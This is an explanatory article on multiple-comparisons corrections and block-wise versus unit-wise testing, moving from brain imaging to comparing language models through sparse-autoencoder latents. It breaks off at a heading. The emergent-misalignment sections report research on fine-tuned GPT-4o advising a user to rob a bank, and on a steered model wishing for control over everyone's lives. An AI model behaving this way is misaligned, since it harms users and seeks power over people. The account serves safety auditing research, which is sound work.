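# Testing in blocks or one by one: screening model features and safety evaluation categories for real differences

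## Why testing thousands of things at once needs a correction

The multiple comparisons problem is the tendency of a large batch of statistical tests to produce apparent findings by chance alone. When there is nothing to find, a single test at the usual significance threshold gives a false alarm one time in twenty, so thousands of such tests on the same data give hundreds of false alarms. Statistical corrections reduce that number, but every correction also makes real effects harder to detect, and this loss of sensitivity usually grows with the number of tests.

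Brain imaging researchers have faced this problem for decades. Functional MRI (fMRI) divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue, and records a signal from each one. To compare patients with healthy people, or one task with another, researchers commonly run the same test at every voxel. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* describes a setting where this means more than 100,000 tests. Other studies map the connections between brain regions and test each connection. *Adaptive Strategy for the Statistical Analysis of Connectomes* (Meskaldji, Ottet and colleagues, 2011) compared such maps between two groups of people with the same genetic syndrome, one with IQs above 70 and one with IQs below 70, but first grouped the connections into subnetworks to run fewer tests.

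Comparing two language models can also involve many tests at once. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes model diffing as looking for differences in internal features or circuits between two models. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations, the numbers passing through one of its layers, as a combination of a few components from a large learned set. Each component is called an SAE latent, and interpretability researchers hope that each stands for something recognizable, such as a topic or a tone. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. Researchers may also train probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property such as sentiment from the activations, with one probe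 per layer or per property. A safety team may instead compare two models' answers in dozens of hazard categories, without examining the models' internals.

In what follows, a unit is the smallest thing tested: one voxel, one brain connection, one latent, one probe result or one evaluation category.

### One test

Suppose two models each answer 200 prompts about fraud. The first gives a harmful answer to 30 of them (15%), and the second to 48 (24%). The null hypothesis is that both models have the same underlying rate and the 9-point gap is due to chance. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance typically produces. Here the standard error is just under 4 points, so z is 2.27.

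*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. For z = 2.27, p is 0.023, counting gaps in either direction. By convention, a result with a p-value at or below 0.05 is called statistically significant.

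This does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2.3% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true. Greenland and colleagues also warn against reading a large p-value as proof of no difference, since a small study can miss a large effect. That warning is important when corrections are applied, because a latent that fails a strict test may still have changed.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. If two models' true rates of harmful answers are 15% and 24%, a comparison with 200 prompts per model reaches significance about 62% of the time. So even without a correction, the test would miss this 9-point difference more than a third of the time.

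### Ten thousand tests

Now run 10,000 tests on units that do not differ. Each has a 5% chance of a false positive, so about 500 come out significant, as Meskaldji and colleagues point out for brain connections. For 100,000 voxels the figure is 5,000. For 2.1 million latents it would be about 105,000. (Wang and colleagues did not select latents this way. They ranked them by how much their average activation rose, kept 1,000 candidates, and then checked whether artificially boosting each one made the model misbehave, which left 10.)

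One of the two standard measures of error across many tests is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. If every null hypothesis is true, the rate for k independent tests at level α is 1 − (1 − α)^k. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives the rate at the 5% level as 9.75% for two tests, 22.62% for five and 40.13% for ten. For 100 tests, it is over 99%.

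The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, counted as zero when nothing is significant. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) because a false positive does less harm in a long list of findings than in a short one. One use they had in mind was screening, such as searching many chemicals for drug candidates, which looks much like a search through latents. Some false leads are tolerable in screening, but too many would overwhelm the follow-up work.

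### Two corrections on one list

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a cutoff of i × 0.05 / m, where m is the number of tests. Take six hazard categories with invented p-values, fraud among them:

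| Rank | Category | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattacks | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | Self-harm | 0.018 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | Fraud | 0.023 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | Privacy | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | Hate speech | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | Medical advice | 0.640 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five categories are significant. With the Bonferroni correction, only cyberattacks is. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts with the largest p-value and works up the ranking until it reaches one at or below its cutoff. Medical advice fails and hate speech fails narrowly, but privacy passes, so privacy and the three categories ranked above it are significant. Self-harm is included even though its p-value of 0.018 is above its own cutoff of 0.0167.

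The Bonferroni correction lowers the power of the fraud comparison from 62% as a single test to about 36% with six tests. With 10,000 tests, the cutoff is 0.000005, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.57, and the power is roughly 1%. Getting back to 62% would then take about 920 prompts per model instead of 200.

Benjamini-Hochberg usually misses fewer real differences than Bonferroni, and how many fewer depends on the other units tested. In a simulation by Benjamini and Hochberg with 32 tests, all on real effects of varying size, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and their procedure detected 65%. With four tests, two of them on real effects, the figures were 62% and 70%. They also reanalyzed a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons, in which the p-value for reduced mortality was 0.0095. That is above Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg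 cutoff of 0.0133 for the fourth-smallest p-value, so only Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the finding.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni only when several results have small p-values. If only one unit in 10,000 differs and nothing else looks significant, its p-value must be no higher than 0.05/10,000, as under Bonferroni. The procedure also limits only the average share of false positives over repeated studies. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a different method with a false discovery target of 10% and selected 129 of 512 latents as related to sentiment in a small language model. The paper suggests that researchers can then report that at most 10% of the 129 are false positives. That claim is too strong because the method limits the expected share, and the share in any one list can be higher.

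The choice of error rate can change which results of an AI evaluation count as significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested all 36 pairwise correlations between nine measures, using scores from 16 models. One of its own measures, Recovery, correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks. All three correlations remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none did under Holm's method, which is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni but also controls the family-wise error rate. Rankings can be affected too. When *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, applied Holm's method to all 36 pairings of nine models, three gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant.

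Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when units are correlated. Neighboring voxels tend to rise and fall together, so 100,000 of them hold far fewer than 100,000 independent pieces of information, but Bonferroni still corrects for 100,000 tests. *Choice of Processing Pipelines for T1‐Weighted Brain MRI Impacts Association and Prediction* measured this on brain scans. Under the processing method with the most correlation between neighboring points, a correction meant to allow a 5% family-wise error rate allowed only 0.5%. The extra strictness reduces the power to detect real differences.

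### The salmon

The best-known argument for correction comes from an MRI scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a 2009 conference poster, Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in 8,064 voxels. At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, several of them clustered in the brain cavity. None were significant after correction for either the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate, even with the permitted rate relaxed to 25%.

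At that threshold, about eight false positives would be expected by chance, so 16 is somewhat high. The analysis smoothed the images, which spreads noise across neighboring voxels and makes false positives clump together. It also didn't account for noise that persists over time. Because false positives can clump, requiring active voxels to come in small clusters, as was common then, is a poor substitute for the correction.

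In a follow-up article with the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2010) checked how common the problem was. In five journals, between 60% and about 75% of the 2008 fMRI studies they examined had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 studies had. The statistician Thomas Nichols later estimated, in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), that about 13,000 fMRI papers had used no correction. He cautioned that some of them tested only a few chosen regions and that nobody should dismiss the rest without reading them.

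### The randomized network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a language model in place of the fish. It uses BERT, an older text model, with its weights set at random so that it has learned nothing. The paper runs 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model, averages the activations over each sentence, and reduces every layer to its principal components, the main directions in which the activations vary. It then correlates each component with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations are significant at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicts sentiment with some success.

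The correlations are individually weak and were deliberately left uncorrected. According to the paper, they would probably not survive Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg. In a larger run with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer stood out when compared with probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. This is probably because a random network still turns different words into different numbers, and the words of a film review reveal a lot about its sentiment.

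No multiplicity correction can fix this, because chance did not produce the result. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for their names. On the raw word embeddings, before the first layer had processed anything, the probes beat random guessing with a z-score of around 100, enough to clear any Bonferroni cutoff. Comparing the model with copies whose layers were randomized gives evidence about what the layers learned, and the model's final layers still came out ahead, with a z-score of about 25.

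The remedy is to use a different null hypothesis, that the trained network does no better than an untrained one of the same design. *PhysSAE* (2026) adopted this null hypothesis for networks trained to solve physics equations, after finding that the more familiar test, shuffling the data, was useless for them. Every concept examined passed the shuffle test easily, simply because the concepts vary smoothly across space and shuffling destroys that smoothness.

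Comparisons against random networks also need a correction for the number of tests. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Reaching the Bonferroni cutoff for 10,000 latents would require about 200,000 random networks.

A significant latent may also have no effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected latents with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and then switched them off one at a time. In one example, which they chose after the fact, a model was completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The correction had dealt with chance associations, but finding out whether the model uses a latent takes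 an intervention.

Researchers still have to account for chance, and how strict the correction must be depends heavily on how many tests they run. There are three main approaches. The first is to sort the units into blocks, such as anatomical regions or hazard categories, before looking at the results, and then test one summary number per block. The second is to test every unit and accept a stricter cutoff. The third is to test the blocks first, then the units inside the blocks that pass.

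## The case for pooling into blocks before testing

Pooling makes sense when real differences are broad. Suppose a disease slightly weakens the signal throughout one region of the brain. Testing the region voxel by voxel could easily miss this, because each voxel changes only a little and only large changes remain significant after correcting for thousands of tests. If researchers average the region first, much of the noise cancels while the small changes remain, and they need one test instead of thousands.

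Meskaldji, Cammoun and colleagues worked out this argument for brain images in *Efficient statistical analysis of large correlated multivariate datasets* (2010). In a 2011 article on brain connections, they developed it further and applied it to patients.

Block-wise testing runs one test per block on a summary statistic, usually the mean of the block's units. Unit-wise testing tests every unit separately. An effect is diffuse if there is a real difference in many units of a block, often a small one in each, and isolated if there is a real difference in only one unit or very few.

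### The procedure

The researcher first divides the units into blocks, with each unit in exactly one block. For voxels, the blocks come from an atlas of brain anatomy. For connections, a block can be all the connections between two brain regions or all those within one region.

The blocks have to come from prior knowledge or from separate data. A researcher who looked at the results, grouped the highest values into a block and then tested their mean would find a difference even in pure noise. Neumann, Peitek and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing anatomical information for signal detection in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, compare the options. An atlas costs little, but its regions may not fit the task under study. A separate experiment can locate better regions but costs more. Some methods stay valid when researchers choose regions after seeing the data, but they have to allow for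 every region someone might have chosen, which makes the multiple comparisons problem much worse.

The next step is to choose a statistic to summarize each block. The mean is the simplest choice. The median and Huber's estimator, a kind of mean that limits the influence of extreme values, are less sensitive to outliers. For a network of brain connections, the statistic could also be the share of possible connections that exist, or a measure of how efficiently the network links its parts. Meskaldji and colleagues recommend choosing a statistic that is meaningful for the study rather than using the mean by default.

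The researcher then tests each block's statistic and applies Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg or another correction to the resulting p-values. The researcher can also look inside the significant blocks afterwards, but this is two-stage testing and raises a separate problem of error control.

A significant block shows that something in the block differs, but not which units do. So when block-wise testing has more power than unit-wise testing, it has more power to answer a less specific question. Meskaldji and colleagues point this out themselves.

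### Two sources of power

Suppose there are M units in K blocks, and a block has b units. Measure each unit's difference in standard errors, so that the noise in every unit has a standard deviation of 1. With a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, and looking only for increases, a unit is significant if its value is above

Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05/M),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the z-score that a normally distributed variable stays below with that probability.

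Replacing units with blocks changes this threshold in two ways. There are now K tests, so K takes the place of M. The noise also shrinks. If the noise in the b units is independent, their sum has a variance of b. Dividing the sum by b to get the mean divides the variance by b², which leaves 1/b, so the standard deviation of the mean is 1/√b. A block is therefore significant if its mean is above

(1/√b) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05/K).

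If every unit in the block has the same real difference Δ, the block's expected mean difference is also Δ, so averaging reduces the noise without shrinking the effect.

Pooling often helps more by reducing noise than by reducing the number of tests. Suppose 64 units are grouped into six blocks, and all 12 units in one block differ by one standard error. Testing units one by one detects any given one of these 12 only 1.5% of the time. Correcting for six tests instead of 64, without averaging, would raise this to only 8%. Averaging the 12 units while still correcting for 64 tests detects the block's difference 62% of the time, and making both changes detects it 86% of the time.

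In simulations where every unit of an affected block differed, Meskaldji and colleagues found in 2010 that even two-unit blocks tested with a Bonferroni correction had more power than single units tested with Benjamini-Hochberg. The block tests also controlled the family-wise error rate, while in one setting unit-wise Benjamini-Hochberg almost always produced at least one false positive.

Splitting each region into smaller units makes the unit-wise correction stricter, but it also gives each block more values to average. Block-wise testing gains power from this as long as the smaller units are not much noisier than the larger ones. In scanner data they usually are much noisier, which limits the gain.

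The calculation depends heavily on the noise being independent across units. Suppose 10,000 units are split into 100 blocks of 100, and every unit in one block differs by half a standard error. Testing units one by one would detect a given unit in that block less than once in 20,000 attempts. With independent noise, testing by block detects the block 96% of the time. But if the noise in every pair of units in the block has a correlation of 0.1, the block's mean is only as precise as the mean of about nine independent units, and the power falls to about 4%.

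This is awkward for brain imaging, because Meskaldji and colleagues justify their blocks partly by the correlation between neighboring units. Averaging preserves whatever the units share, so the correlation helps if it comes from a real effect and hurts if it comes from noise. A researcher can avoid extra false positives from correlated noise by calculating each person's block mean and comparing those means between groups, because the test then measures the actual noise in the mean. However, the power can still be far lower than the formula predicts.

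### A worked example

Meskaldji and colleagues illustrated the method in 2010 with a simulated 8 by 8 grid of z-scores, divided into six blocks. The top four rows are split into blocks three, two and three columns wide, and so are the bottom four. Only the 12 units in the top-left block have a real effect, with an average z-score of 3. The rest are noise around zero, except for a few very large values added as outliers.

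For 64 tests, the unit threshold is 3.16. Five of the 12 real effects exceed it. Three outliers (6.32, 6.23 and 9.18) also exceed it, and the authors count them as false positives.

For six tests the block threshold is 0.691 for blocks of 12 units and 0.846 for blocks of eight. Three of the six block means that the authors printed do not match the values in their grid. All three match the figures they give for Huber's estimator, so this is probably a copying error. Recalculating the means gives:

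| Block | Units | Threshold | Printed mean | Recalculated mean | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 12 | 0.691 | 3.08 | 3.01 | Yes |
| Top middle | 8 | 0.846 | 0.04 | 0.04 | No |
| Top right | 12 | 0.691 | 1.15 | 1.15 | Yes |
| Bottom left | 12 | 0.691 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |
| Bottom middle | 8 | 0.846 | −0.02 | −0.22 | No |
| Bottom right | 12 | 0.691 | −0.12 | 0.49 | No |

The errors do not change which blocks are significant. Block-wise testing easily finds the top-left block. It also flags the top-right block because the outliers 6.32 and 6.23 pull up the mean. The authors count this as a false positive and note that the median and Huber's estimator avoid it.

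The largest value in the grid, 9.18, is in the bottom-right block. The other 11 values there average −0.30, so the block mean is 0.49, below the threshold. The authors count this as a success because they planted the value as an outlier that the method should not flag.

If the 9.18 had been a real difference, block-wise testing would have failed seriously, because it reports nothing in that part of the grid. Chance alone would produce a value that high in only about two of every 10²⁰ tests, and unit-wise testing easily detects it. With the same 11 neighbors, the value would have had to reach about 11.6 to make the block significant. Switching to the median would also hide the two large values in the top-right block. The example shows that block-wise testing ignores isolated values, but whether that is a strength depends on whether those values are real differences, which was decided in advance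 here.

### Simulated brain networks

For a more realistic test, Meskaldji and colleagues started with brain connection maps from 15 real people. They simulated 15 more maps by drawing the strength of each connection from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the original 15, and setting negative values to zero. Each block contained the connections between two of 66 brain regions. The researchers picked some blocks at random and strengthened some of the connections in each.

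They then compared four strategies: testing single connections, the mean of each block, the share of a block's connections with a strength above zero, and the mean and share jointly. The table gives the average power in percent, first with Bonferroni and then with Benjamini-Hochberg. This is the power to find an affected connection for the first strategy and an affected block for the other three.

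| Effect size | Single connections | Block mean | Share above zero | Mean and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 5.3 | 13.3 / 66.1 | 34.6 / 87.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 11.4 | 23.3 / 77.4 | 49.3 / 92.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 / 7.3 | 2.8 / 60.7 | 46.9 / 86.0 | 74.5 / 97.7 |
| 1.0 | 0 / 24.9 | 6.0 / 57.5 | 61.0 / 90.9 | 83.4 / 98.8 |
| 1.5 | 0 / 90.9 | 34.9 / 98.7 | 88.3 / 95.7 | 96.1 / 99.8 |

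With Bonferroni, testing single connections found nothing at any effect size, while testing block means found some of the affected blocks but missed most of them. With Benjamini-Hochberg, block means had the largest advantage at middling effect sizes and almost none at 1.5. (The dip from 60.7 to 57.5 is odd, since a larger effect should be easier to find. It may be a misprint or an accident of the simulation.) The choice of correction also mattered a lot. At an effect size of 1.0, single connections with Benjamini-Hochberg had about four times the power of block means with Bonferroni.

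The paper also tried a stricter method of controlling the false discovery rate, which remains valid however the tests depend on one another. At an effect size of 1.5, testing connections individually with this method detected 38.5% of the affected connections, while testing block means detected 84.8% of the affected blocks.

The last two columns look far better than the block means, but the way the authors created the second group may have inflated those results. If only two of the 15 real people have a connection, its average strength is slightly above zero, and a normal distribution with that average gives a positive value more than half the time. Many of the invented people would therefore have the connection, even in blocks that the authors did not change. A test that counts connections could detect this difference anywhere in the brain, and the table omits the false positive rates that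 would reveal it. The comparison between single connections and block means is safer, although replacing negative values with zero also raises the means slightly.

### Patients with a deletion syndrome

In 2011, Meskaldji and colleagues compared two groups of young people with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, a genetic condition that often lowers IQ. One group had 14 patients with IQs above 70, averaging 80, and the other had 12 with IQs below 70, averaging 60.

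The authors divided each brain into 83 small regions, which gave 3,486 connections to test, including those within a region. With the Bonferroni correction, a connection needed a p-value below about 0.000014 to count as significant. No connection differed significantly between the groups, whichever measure of connection strength they used. The authors attribute this to the small groups, the similarity between patients who all have the same syndrome, and the correction itself.

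They then grouped the regions into 13 lobes. The connections within each lobe and between each pair of lobes formed 91 blocks, averaging 38 connections each. The Bonferroni cutoff rose to about 0.00055. Three blocks were significant under Benjamini-Hochberg at a 10% false discovery rate, and one of these also passed Bonferroni.

The authors found five connections that differed within the three blocks. Four were weaker in the patients with lower IQs, including the connection between the right caudate and the putamen, two structures deep in the brain. The fifth, between the left putamen and part of the left temporal lobe, was stronger. Earlier studies had often found abnormal anatomy in several of these areas in people with the syndrome, which makes the result more plausible. Meskaldji, Vasung and colleagues (2015) later developed this kind of follow-up into a method that screens the blocks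 first.

This is the most attractive kind of result for pooling, since testing one by one found nothing and pooling gave five specific leads from the same data. It is still weak evidence that pooling finds real differences. Nobody knows the true differences between these patients, so the five connections can't be checked against them. The paper also tries several summary statistics, including the mean, the share of connections present and combinations of measures, and does not report which produced the three blocks. Its correction covers the 91 blocks but not the choice among statistics.

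### Why accept the loss

Meskaldji and colleagues knew that averaging discards information about single units. They defended this in 2010 by arguing that, in the method's intended uses, researchers are not interested in very small regions and rarely take isolated significant units seriously, so ignoring such units makes the method more robust. Neumann and colleagues take a similar view of fMRI. They consider scattered signals in single voxels likely to be artifacts and signals across larger connected areas much more plausible.

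The 2011 article makes a further, practical argument for blocks. Brains differ in shape, so a small unit never covers exactly the same tissue in every person. A real effect may fall in one unit in one patient and in the neighboring unit in the next, which weakens it in any comparison of single units. Both units will probably be in the same block unless they are close to its edge, so pooling can recover effects that imperfect alignment has spread across units.

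The 2011 article also discusses the disadvantages of grouping more openly. It gives loss of information as the main one. For example, when only one unit in a block has an effect, the other units dilute it. The mean also works poorly when some units in a block increase and others decrease, because the changes cancel. The authors expected neither problem to be common in brain imaging. They calculated that a block test is more powerful than a unit test whenever the number of affected units exceeds the square root of the block's size, and they thought that brain regions would often meet this condition.

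### How broad brain effects are

They had assumed this about the brain without measuring it. Noble, Mejia and colleagues (2022) later had enough data to check it in *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*. They used scans of about 1,000 people in the Human Connectome Project, taken at rest and during seven tasks, such as gambling or using language. The units were the 35,778 connections between 268 brain regions. To form the blocks, they sorted the regions into ten groups and pooled the connections within each group and between each pair of groups, which made 55 networks.

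The authors treated the differences between task and rest in the full dataset as the truth. For each task, they drew 500 random samples at each of three sizes (40, 80 and 120 people) and counted how often each method found those differences.

With 40 people, more than most such studies have, testing single connections had an average power of 10% with Bonferroni correction and 40% with false discovery rate control. Testing networks with false discovery rate control had an average power of 75%. A single test of the whole brain reached 100%, but it can only show that something differs somewhere. The field's usual compromise is to test clusters, which are groups of neighboring connections that pass an initial threshold. Even with 120 people, these tests had adequate power for less than half of the connections.

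This was because the effects were broad. In the full dataset, an average of 87% of connections and 97% of networks differed significantly between task and rest, with the false discovery rate controlled. Pooling also made the effects stand out more, with 58% of networks showing at least a medium effect (half a standard deviation), compared with 23% of connections.

This appears to explain most of the gain when the false discovery rate is controlled. With 40 people, the power to detect a medium effect was 80% for a connection and 85% for a network, so testing fewer things made little difference by itself. Networks did better mainly because more of them had effects of that size. That fits the calculation above, where averaging helped more than running fewer tests. Noble and colleagues set the same condition for averaging, that the pooled units should share an effect but have fairly independent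 noise.

Pooling made the findings less precise. In the networks that the tests flagged, only about 70% of the connections had a true effect in the same direction as the network. The benchmark treated every connection as having some effect, so the rest must have changed in the opposite direction. Someone who read a significant decrease in a network as a decrease in each of its connections would be wrong about roughly 30% of them.

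Comparing tasks with rest also favors pooling, since almost the whole brain changes. The resting scans were longer than the task scans, which made the differences even larger. When the authors repeated the analysis with weaker and sparser effects, power fell but the methods compared with one another much as before, and sparsity reduced precision most for the network tests. Links between brain connections and behavior are roughly ten times smaller than these task effects, and the authors note that earlier work on such links found no apparent difference between testing connections and testing networks. They also warn that very broad tests can obscure a local effect, such as a disease that begins in one area.

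Cravo, Fischbach and colleagues (2026), in *PRISME*, closely reproduced the power estimates using five of the tasks and new, faster software. The check was not independent, because Noble is a co-author and the data came from the same project. They also ran 40 new comparisons on data from a large study of American adolescents. The easiest differences to detect were between boys and girls at rest. With 200 participants, the network tests had more than 80% power, but so did tests of single connections with false discovery rate control. Pooling is therefore less necessary when effects are strong and samples are large.

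### Regions fitted to each person

Pooling also depends on where the boundaries are. The boundaries in a standard atlas are based on an average brain, which may not match anyone in the study. Neumann and colleagues therefore used software to mark the anatomical regions on each participant's own scan.

They tested this on existing data from 11 programmers, who had worked out line by line what pieces of code did or had searched similar code for syntax errors. The team that collected the data had found no significant difference between the two tasks anywhere in the brain. It found differences in three areas only after restricting the analysis to areas from an earlier experiment.

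Neumann and colleagues calculated a p-value for each person and region instead of averaging the region's voxels. Each p-value was for the hypothesis that fewer than a set share of the region's voxels responded differently to the two tasks. They then combined each region's p-values across people with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so moderate evidence from many people can amount to strong evidence. They found six significant regions at a family-wise error rate of 5%, without needing the earlier experiment.

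The six regions overlapped with one of the three areas that the original team had reported, in the left temporal lobe, but not with the other two, in the frontal and parietal lobes. In the earlier experiment, the parietal area was a cluster of 1,777 voxels that did not line up with any anatomical region. The region it overlapped most had more than 6,300 voxels, and the cluster covered only 304 of them, less than 5%. In a neighboring region with a similar overlap, only three of the 11 participants had small p-values, which was not enough for Fisher's method.

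The authors acknowledge that their approach can miss a small cluster in a large region. They suggest using finer atlases or defining regions by function instead of anatomy. To define functional regions, researchers would first have to scan each participant doing standard tasks. These regions are also available only for parts of the brain with well-understood specialties, and reading code draws on a complex mix of abilities that varies between programmers.

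## The case for testing every unit separately

A safety team has more reason to take a single odd latent seriously than brain researchers have with a single odd voxel, which is often an artifact. If training strengthened one latent that pushes a model toward harmful advice, that latent may be the only important difference, and averaging over its block could hide it.

Two arguments for pooling brain data are also weaker here. A scanner adds noise to every voxel, but a model produces essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text. The remaining randomness comes from the choice of prompts, the sampling of answers and the training run. Imperfect alignment is less of a problem because researchers who apply one SAE to a model before and after further training compare the same latent both times, although its role in the model may have changed.

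The cutoff also rises slowly with the number of tests. Under a Bonferroni correction, going from 10,000 tests to 2.1 million raises the required z-score only from about 4.57 to about 5.58.

### The toxic persona

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Wang and colleagues produced it in GPT-4o by fine-tuning the model on incorrect advice. After training on bad car maintenance advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

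To find out what had changed inside the model, they asked the original and fine-tuned versions 44 questions likely to bring out misalignment, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They averaged each latent's activation over the text and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They then averaged these differences over nine misaligned models, ranked all 2.1 million latents by their average increase, and kept the top 1,000, or less than 0.05%.

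The researchers then used steering, which adds a latent's direction to the model's activations while it writes. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidates at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects. Steering in the opposite direction with these latents also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

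The strongest of the ten latents responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. When they steered GPT-4o with it and prompted the model to make one wish, the output was a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. The change in this latent alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison.

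The latent also rose before misalignment appeared. In mixes of correct and incorrect training data, it rose substantially with only 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. This is probably the best evidence for watching single latents, because a test of the model's answers alone would have missed the change.

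In a real audit, auditors may not know which questions bring out the bad behavior. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using 100 random examples from each model's fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions. The table compares the two rankings.

| Latent | Rank on the 44 questions | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
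| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and eight of the ten were still in the top 1,000. But this replaced only the first step, and steering still required questions that reveal misalignment and a way to grade the answers. The researchers suggest that reading the texts that most activate each latent might have been enough to spot the important ones.

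A large change is also a poor guide to a latent's effect. Nine latents rose more than the toxic persona latent on the 44 questions, and 57 did on the fine-tuning data. A shortlist of 100 from the first ranking would have missed six of the ten. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the misbehavior, the fine-tuning was brief, and misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes it caused.

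### What ranking and steering leave open

The search did not test whether any latent had changed by more than chance would explain. It produced no p-values, so it controlled neither the family-wise error rate nor the false discovery rate. Some latents will rank at the top of 2.1 million noisy differences even if training changed nothing. Ranking by the raw average also favors latents with large activations, so a small but consistent rise might not make the shortlist.

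*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that other ranking measures have their own biases, using SAEs for two small Pythia models. Ranking latents by how often they fired picked out ones that were always on and had "the" as their top token. Another measure divided a token's frequency when a latent fires by its overall frequency. If a latent fires on every occurrence of a rare token, this score depends only on how rarely the latent fires, whether the token appeared twice or 50 times.

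Steering separately tests whether boosting a latent makes the model misbehave. A latent that made the shortlist by chance would probably fail this test, so the ten are much more credible than they would be from the ranking alone. However, choosing the best ten of 1,000 by their scores on 44 questions tends to exaggerate their effects on those questions. The search also gives no estimate of how many important latents it missed. It excluded latents that became less active and never tested steering with those outside the shortlist.

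It also steered with one latent at a time, which can miss effects that depend on several. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found three latents in a small Qwen model that they could suppress individually without damaging its recipes or its instructions for changing a tire. When they suppressed all three together, the model filled both with placeholder text.

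Guo and colleagues describe a method that could make the shortlist unnecessary. A single backward pass, the calculation normally used to train a model, measures how sensitive an output is to every activation. This gives an estimate of the effect of removing each latent, for all latents at once. Among latents whose removal had any effect, the estimate predicted the direction of the effect 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. But the output they used was the probability of one known answer, and the method is harder to apply to misalignment, which is judged from whole replies.

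Random latents can provide the missing comparison for steering. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) steers with random groups of features, each the same size as the group under study, and uses the results as the null distribution. (Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they imitate what part of a model does to its input.) The comparison shows whether steering with the chosen features has more effect than steering with random ones.

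In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B with better safeguards. They shortlisted the latents that had fallen most as well as those that had risen most. To pass, a latent had to cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They searched with the same 44 questions but used separate questions for the final evaluation, so their results don't depend on the questions used to select the latents.

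They then fine-tuned the model again, adding a penalty whenever a selected latent moved beyond its original level in the harmful direction. They had found the latents using bad financial advice, but the penalty worked across six subjects. At one setting, it reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. This is strong evidence that a small set of individually chosen latents can have a large effect. With prolonged training, though, misalignment returned, apparently through other latents or layers.

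### Correcting for every latent

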